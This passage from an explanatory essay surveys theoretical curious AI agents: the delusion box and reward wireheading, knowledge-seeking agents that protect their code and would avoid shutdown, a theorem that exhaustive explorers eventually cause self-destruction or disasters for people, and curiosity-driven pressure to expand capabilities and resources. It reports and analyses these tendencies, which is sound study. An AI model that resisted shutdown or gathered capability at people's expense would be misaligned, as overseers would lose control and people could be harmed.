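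In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. A reward-seeking agent uses the box to keep its reward at the maximum, and a prediction-seeking agent uses it to feed itself a predictable signal. A knowledge-seeking agent starts with all the programs that could be generating its observations and tries to rule out as many as it can, giving more weight to those it considers more probable. Signals it produces itself don't help it rule out anything about the outside world, so it has no lasting use for the box.

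Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. The knowledge-seeking agent now had to protect its code so that it could keep choosing informative actions. They describe it as "somewhat more timorous" than before. It values survival only as a means to further learning, since an agent can stay intact for years without learning anything. This is the closest the theory comes to a curious agent resisting shutdown.

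They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their arguments are mostly informal and concern agents with more computing power than any real machine could have. They also tested only whether an agent would pursue the goal its designers gave it, which the knowledge-seeking agent does. Alexander's AI that dissects people to learn about them would pass the same test, since learning is its goal.

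Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent could get addicted to noise and stare at a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that this agent seeks entropy, meaning observations that are hard to predict, while its successor seeks information, meaning observations that change its beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The first toss gives it 0.22 nats of information on average. Once it is certain that the coin is fair, further tosses give it no information, although each still has 0.69 nats of entropy.

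Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proved that the newer agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In a trap, the agent would see the same things whatever it did, so it would have nothing left to learn. A permanent shutdown is at least as bad for learning, so an agent of this kind that understood what a shutdown was, and still had things to learn, should avoid it too.

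### Exploration that never stops

*Maximal* curiosity could also mean trying everything. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that explores this thoroughly ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem covers any agent that is certain, in every computable world, to eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. Unlike agents driven only by novelty or prediction error, these agents receive an outside reward and explore to find more of it.

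The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up on some sequence of actions after a thousand attempts. There is a computable world that looks the same up to that point, but in which the next attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent's guarantee also covers that world, so it can't stop after a thousand attempts or any other number. If one of the things it keeps trying has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of survival is at most about 37 percent over 100 attempts and 0.004 percent over 1,000.

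The result assumes that the world never restarts, unlike an Atari game, that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever, and that the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. If those opportunities stop coming, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer harm itself. The theorem gives no time limit, so the agent could last a very long time.

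The theorem covers any event that would show in the record of the agent's actions and observations, not only the agent's own destruction. If such an agent kept getting chances to cause a disaster for people, and could observe the disaster, it would eventually cause it or lose the ability to. An AI that explored this thoroughly would at some point try interfering with humanity, whereas Musk's argument assumes that a very curious AI would leave humanity alone so that it could keep watching.

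An agent can escape the theorem by declining to investigate questions that are not worth the risk. AIXI can do this. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and an untested one may give 1 from some unknown time onward, or never. Trying the untested action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt would lower it to below 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. Orseau's agent can decline a trap for a similar reason. It maximizes the knowledge it expects to gain and has no outside reward that might suddenly jump to its maximum, so their proof does not directly apply to it.

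Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human, so its curiosity stays within limits the mentor sets. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control goes to zero. The mentor doesn't have to recognize every danger. People avoid many disastrous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and an agent that explores only by watching people will avoid most of them too.

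### Pressure to become more capable

An agent that runs out of things it can learn may still be able to improve its means of learning. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, argues that curiosity creates pressure for "capability expansion". He defines curiosity as learning progress, which depends on what an agent can sense, do, remember and compute. If one of these limits its learning, the agent should prefer actions that relax that limit, as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He suggests that an agent aware of its own limits may be most curious about what would happen without them.

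Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step from learning, and could spend 50 steps earning nothing while it builds sensors that would double that reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the upgrade raises its total discounted reward from 100 to 121. If running the new sensors uses up 0.4 of the reward per step, the total falls to 97, and the agent does better without them. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent looks only about ten steps ahead and would never start the upgrade. The pressure to upgrade therefore applies to an agent that looks far enough ahead, can change its own equipment, and loses little reward by doing so.

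Csaky's paper is a research agenda that presents the idea as a hypothesis to test. He predicts that agents will put resources into better senses, actions and communication until the gains no longer justify the resources used. The prediction would fail if agents ignored clearly worthwhile improvements, or kept pursuing improvements regardless of the resources required. The Atari agents could not have shown this behavior, because no joystick move could give them more memory or a sharper view. The nearest case is Oudeyer's humanoid with the toy crane, which used a tool to extend its reach, but researchers had put the tool in front of it.

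Csaky thinks this pressure is useful, because he wants AI to be part of a joint system in which people and their tools sense and do more together. But the pressure also supports the objection about efficiency, because more sensors and computers need more materials and power. Alexander imagines his curious superintelligence taking the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. Csaky's formula subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and storing memories from the reward for learning. An agent that maximized it would take harm to people into account only if the harm also raised one of those penalties or reduced what the agent could learn.
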